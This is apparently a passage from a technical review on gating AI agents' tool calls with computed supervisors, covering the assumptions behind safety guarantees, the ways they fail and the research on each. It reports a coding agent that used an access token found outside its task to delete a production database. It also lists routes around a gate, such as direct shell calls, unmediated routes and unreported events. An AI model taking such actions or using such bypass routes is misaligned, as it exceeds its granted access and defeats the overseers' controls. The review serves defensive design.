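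SiLR guarantees that lines within their limits at the start never become overloaded, whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes that the real system behaves exactly as the simulator predicts. The guarantee is weaker for lines that are already overloaded, because the 5 percent tolerance applies at every step. Over eight steps it can compound to 1.05⁸, or about 1.48, so an overload could grow by nearly half without a refusal.

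The gate also cannot make the agent finish the repair. In a second simulation, with batteries in buildings, four models using SiLR's gate each recovered in 10 to 15 of 15 runs. Gemma-3-12B recovered least often because in one scenario it stopped before the last action, although the gate had admitted all its proposals. Zhou and colleagues also used only grid scenarios that a planning program could solve, leaving out 252 of the 600 they generated because the planner could not remove every overload.

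Software agents rarely have such an accurate simulator, but a designer can write repairs into the specification. K would then include traces in which a repair follows an unpreventable violation, and a run would count as finished only after the repair. A nonblocking supervisor would keep the repair possible by refusing calls that rule it out.

### Halting halfway through a task

Stopping an agent disables all its remaining calls, including those that would have completed a repair or cleaned up after the task. If the overseer halts the support agent after it grants access to a customer's files but before it revokes that access, the access stays open. On the simulated power grid, refusing every call would leave the lines overloaded. A halt is safe only if the system can be left as it is, or if something other than the halted model can bring it to a safe state.

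When a system stops a model by blocking its output, as Control Room does, the model can't clean up. The harness therefore needs cleanup actions that ordinary code can run, such as revoking temporary credentials and canceling staged releases. If an uncontrollable event could cause harm before the cleanup, these actions must be forcible and fast enough to happen before that event.

A pause gives the overseer a chance to correct a false alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run and can pause the session and alert the user. If there was no problem, the user can let the agent continue. But the task is left half done while the user decides, and the world may change in the meantime.

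Resuming a paused system can also cause harm. OpenAI traced an outage of about 30 minutes to a protective mechanism that had paused part of its system for assigning computing capacity to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several model-serving programs out of service. A harness that resumes a paused agent can reduce this risk by checking each held call against the current state and running the calls one at a time.

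## Carrying a guarantee over to the running system

OpenAI's outage happened because software acted on outdated information about the system it was changing. A computed supervisor carries the same risk. The proofs so far are about the plant, which is a model, and they protect a deployed agent only if that model matches the running system. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which it does.

### The four assumptions

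The running system includes the language model, the harness, the tools and the services they reach. Its full state covers every file, message and credential, which is far too much to list. The model's state records only a few facts, such as whether a freeze is in force and whether the agent holds an unspent approval, so a vast number of real states can correspond to one model state. Gu and Zhu assume the following:

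- *Correct start.* The model's first state describes the system as it really is at that moment.
- *Matching steps.* If the model's state is correct before a permitted call or an outside event, it is still correct after the model has recorded that step. Reasoning, drafting and other internal steps leave the model's state unchanged and correct.
- *Complete list of forbidden states.* If a real state is unsafe, the model forbids every state that describes it.
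- *Complete mediation.* Every consequential action by the agent passes the gate before it happens, and the harness learns of every outside event and records it.

Gu and Zhu state in Theorem 1 that if these assumptions hold and the supervisor is safe on the model, the running system never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that, after every step, the model's state is correct and reachable under supervision. Both are true at the start. By complete mediation, the next step is a permitted call, a recorded uncontrollable event or an internal step. The supervisor permitted the call, and it always permits uncontrollable events, so in either case the model moves to another reachable state. Because steps match, the new state is correct. An internal step doesn't change the model's state. Since the supervisor is safe, the model never enters a forbidden state,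 and since the list of forbidden states is complete, the real state is safe too.

This argument requires every real step to have a counterpart in the model, but the model may also contain steps that never happen in reality. This one-way match is enough for safety but not for the nonblocking property. In the model of the two-phase rollout, a staged release caught in a freeze can still go live because a *thaw* can lift the freeze. If nobody at the company ever lifts a freeze, the real release waits forever, even though all four assumptions hold.

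### Five ways to lose the guarantee

For each assumption, Gu and Zhu give a case in which only that assumption fails, which shows that none is redundant. They give two cases for complete mediation, one for actions and one for events.

| What fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct start | The model begins with an approval that no human gave, so the gate permits a rollout nobody approved |
| Matching steps | The harness records a call that deletes the production database as a deletion in the staging environment, where developers test |
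| Complete list of forbidden states | The designer forgot to forbid the states that follow a credential leak, so the supervisor does nothing to prevent one |
| Mediation of actions | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
| Reporting of events | An incident freezes releases, but the harness never learns of it and permits a release |

The designer has to get the starting state and the forbidden states right when writing the model. Whether the running system's steps match the model's depends on the component that translates proposals into events, which Gu and Zhu consider the most error-prone part in practice.

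An accident in April 2026 resembled two of these cases. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), a coding agent hit a credential mismatch while working in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume with a single call, which destroyed the production database and the volume's backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. A gate on the agent's listed tools would not have covered a direct call made with that token. A gate that received the call could still have allowed it if the gate had misclassified the volume as part of the staging environment.

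### Events that nobody reports

A designer can force the agent to act only through the gate because the agent runs on a machine the designer controls. A sandbox closes the other routes out of that machine, and a broker keeps the credentials. Outside events start elsewhere, so even a strict sandbox cannot ensure that the harness receives a message when, for example, a data center fails.

How the harness learns of an event therefore depends on where the event comes from. The harness receives the result of a call because it ran the call. A designer can arrange for a human decision to take effect only when the person enters it through the harness. But for an incident, or the completion of a rollout already under way, the harness depends on a report from the source, sent over a channel where an attacker cannot forge reports. Even a monitor like the one that Hempel and colleagues place at the boundary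 of a virtual machine, which runs on every event in both directions, observes only what crosses that boundary, so it can detect a message about an incident but not an incident that nobody has reported.

Gu and Zhu add an alarm for some errors. If the harness receives a report of an event that is impossible in the model's current state, such as the completion of a rollout that never started, it stops permitting calls and asks a human. An unreported event cannot trigger this alarm. Neither can a late report of an incident, because an incident is possible at almost any time. Gu and Zhu therefore require each such report to arrive before the harness permits the next call. Before each release, for example, the harness could ask the source of freezes whether one is in effect.

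An incident could still begin between the answer and the release, so Gu and Zhu also require a permitted call to take effect together with the model's update, with no outside event in between. Over a network, this usually requires a freeze check inside the deployment service. The harness must also process calls and events one at a time.

### Counting the routes around a gate

*CONTINUITY* (2026) presents a system in which protected actions require a valid permit. One of its tests deliberately opens a direct route to a protected action, and the action happens even though every permit check on the normal route works correctly. The designer therefore has to list the kinds of effect that need protection and route every interface that can cause them through the permit check.

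Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, made such a list for an experimental operating system with a gate in its kernel. Of 59 routes from an agent to the system, 43 pass through a check and 10 only read information or touch nothing that needs protection. The other 6 reach protected resources without passing the gate. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gate covered all of 123 routes, and Son replaced that claim with the new count. While the 6 routes stay open, the transfer theorem gives no guarantee for a rule that an agent could use one of them to break.

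Son also excludes a timing problem, in which a gate approves a file path that points to a different file by the time the tool opens it. This cannot happen in Son's system if the agent does one thing at a time, but it can if several operations run at once, in which case the steps no longer match in the theorem's sense.

Some routes run through an approved tool. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a gate on system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system. The gate can block one harmful request during a tool's run and let the harmless ones continue. A language model decides on requests that a preset profile does not cover, and it can extend a permission to everything below a folder. This avoids repeated checks, but one wrong decision can then allow access to the whole folder.

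### Environments that no model covers

Gu and Zhu keep the model finite by including only consequential operations, even though an agent that browses the web and runs programs meets situations that nobody listed in advance. A web page changes nothing in the model until the agent proposes a call, and the harness refuses any proposal that matches no event in the model. If the designer forgot an action, the harness therefore refuses it, which makes the agent less useful but no less safe.

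The same answer does not work for outside events, because the harness cannot refuse them. If the designer forgot one, the harness halts when it receives a report of it, but by then the event has already happened.

For an agent with a short list of tools and no other credentials, the answer works apart from this gap. For a general coding agent with a shell, it narrows the guarantee to effects that cross a boundary where a gate can recognize them.

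### Too many states

There can be too many states to compute a supervisor. In Gu and Zhu's Petri net, an approval can carry the fingerprint of the patch it belongs to. Before the algorithm can remove states, it has to split the place that holds approvals into one place for each possible fingerprint. With 1,000 fingerprints, there are 1,000 places, and if each may or may not hold an approval, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. An event that depends on two such values has up to a million versions.

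One reply is to use compact representations, such as the place that counts approvals without listing states. The freeze rule still needs the search, because an incident can invalidate the rule's condition.

Another reply is to compute the supervisor from parts. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) uses several levels for systems built from many component models, instead of one supervisor for the whole. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) combines the parts of a plant step by step and can discard losing states along the way. Even with a very basic rule for choosing which parts to combine, this was significantly better than building the whole plant at once. But an intermediate combination can still become too large, depending on the order. Supervisors computed separately for different rules can also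 conflict, as with the changelog and release rules. Gu and Zhu leave modular computation to future work.

These replies work for small systems and for large ones whose parts interact little. The number of states limits which supervisors a designer can compute, but it does not weaken the guarantee of a supervisor already found. Merging states or events to save space, however, can undermine that guarantee. If the model has a single event for deleting a database, the supervisor cannot permit the deletion in staging and forbid it in production. A designer who then treats the event as harmless violates the assumption about forbidden states.

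### Rules that are wrong or incomplete

A supervisor can enforce its rules correctly and still allow actions the designer meant to prevent, if the rules are incomplete. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) give an example in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, where an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report, once. If the only rule is that the text must be public, the agent can send her unrelated public text. The designer can add a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields, but an attacker can get the agent to run that tool on a different document. A further rule that the tool's input must be the report prevents this and still permits all six legitimate orders of the steps.

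Changing the rules later can introduce new errors. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and the harness checks the permission for B first. The designer then widens that permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. It can then delete A again, which the original rules forbade, but it can no longer do the legitimate task of deleting B.

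Shivakumar and colleagues' checks look for the first kind of damage. They certify a change only if every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed is still possible, given the same results from outside. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, the checks certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. Raising the limit on emails to Alice also meets the condition, although it permits a second email that the user did not want. A separate search can look for forbidden runs, but someone must first state what is forbidden. So these methods find inconsistencies and lost workflows, but they support only the claim that the agent follows these rules. People still have to judge whether the rules express what they want.

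The software that enforces the rules can also be wrong. Agenra's core has proofs in Lean, the language that LEANGUARD uses, but Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, the descriptions of what each tool does, and Lean's own compiler and runtime. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running a Lean-verified compression program on automatically generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow (a memory error that attackers can often exploit) in the Lean runtime. According to jmason.ie (2026), which quotes the post, the application code itself had no memory errors in 105 million executions, and both bugs that the test found were outside what the proofs covered. Proofs therefore reduce the amount of code that a designer has to trust, but some always remains.

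### Harm inside a permitted call

Gu and Zhu leave the contents of a permitted call to a separate validator, so their reply to this objection only narrows the claim.

Other researchers have started to fill this gap. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, study arguments that come from a trusted source but that the user did not authorize for this call. For example, an address may come from the company directory but belong to the wrong person. Their system, IntentFlow, checks the source of each sensitive argument and also compares it with a statement of what the user intended. They tested three kinds of check on 50 such attacks:

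| Check | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Source of the argument only | 50 of 50 |
| A check in the style of CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data apart from the agent's plan | 0 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 |

The CaMeL-style check also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. In a test with a live language model, 110 attacks led to 17 corrupted calls, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. Both tests used oracles, which are components assumed to supply correct information, so the results do not measure how well the system would work if it had to infer the user's intention.

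This reply works when the request determines the right value, such as a named recipient or a fixed amount. When harm depends on what a text means, the designer must again rely on a fallible judge.

### Supervisors for a model that may be wrong

If a designer is unsure whether some transition can happen, the simplest precaution is to add it to the plant before computing the supervisor. A supervisor that is safe for the larger plant is also safe for the smaller one, because removing transitions can only remove traces. However, the larger plant may require a stricter supervisor, and sometimes no supervisor can keep it safe.

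Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, start from a finished supervisor and ask which extra transitions it can tolerate. They add a set of transitions to the plant, leave the supervisor unchanged and check whether a forbidden state has become reachable. They then list the largest sets that the supervisor tolerates. It also tolerates any subset of a listed set.

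The two-phase rollout worked through by hand shows the difference between a harmless deviation and a dangerous one. If *start* silently fails, the plant stays in "Ready" while the supervisor records "In flight". The agent gets stuck, but nothing unsafe can follow. The danger arises if somebody announces a *thaw* but the freeze does not end. The plant then stays in "Staged, frozen" while the supervisor records "Staged" and permits *publish*, so the release goes live during a freeze.

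Even a small plant has too many possible deviations to check them all. Shih and colleagues studied a manufacturing cell, a machine with a one-part buffer, which has 101 possible extra transitions and therefore 2¹⁰¹ sets of them. They asked a language model to list only physically plausible faults, then used an ordinary program to check every subset of the list. GPT-5.2 listed 18 transitions, and the supervisor's guarantee still held with 15 of them added at once. It did not hold when unloading could fail, because the part then stays in the buffer while the supervisor records it as gone and lets in another.

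Shih and colleagues also analyzed a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some fatal. The safety controls in the model tolerate an operator who presses "enter" repeatedly, but not one who selects the electron beam by mistake and then selects again. They identify this as the fault behind the real accidents.

The guarantee covers only the listed deviations, and the lists differed a lot. The researchers inspected them by hand to count the feasible ones.

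| System | Transitions in all | GPT-5.2: listed (feasible) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: listed (feasible) | Feasible and on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cell | 108 | 18 (16) | 26 (14) | 13 |
| Therac-25 | 64 | 9 (6) | 21 (8) | 5 |
| Message protocol | 2,048 | 16 (10) | 168 (60) | 5 |

For the message protocol, the two lists together contain 65 feasible deviations, and GPT-5.2 found only 10 of them. For two of the systems, the program could not finish checking Claude's longer lists within 24 hours. Even a list of 26 transitions has 67 million subsets. For an agent, a designer could shorten the work by first testing the deviations that past failures suggest, such as calls that report success but have no effect.

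Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On Robust Supervisory Control of Metric Discrete Event Systems for scLTL Specifications*, address disturbances that may put the goal out of reach. They define a distance between states and assume that a disturbance can make a controllable event lead to a state near the intended one instead. A supervisor is σ-robust if every run comes within distance σ of a goal state despite these disturbances. Their program finds the supervisor with the smallest σ, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of controllable events.

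The paper's one test example is a robot in an eight-room office that has to deliver mail and then make coffee. With the disturbances, the robot can no longer get from the mail room to the coffee room, so no supervisor can complete the task. A 2-robust supervisor exists. The paper is inconsistent about the best supervisor, since it computes a value of 1 for the starting position but calls the result 0-robust.

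The distance in this example depends only on the room, not on how much of the task is done. A robot in the right room can therefore be at distance zero from a goal state without having delivered the mail. The method also assumes that uncontrollable events follow the model exactly, so it does not account for unexpected incidents. It suits tasks where a near miss has some value, such as when a robot stops one room short. A near miss has no value under the freeze rule, because a release that goes live even a minute before the thaw breaks it.
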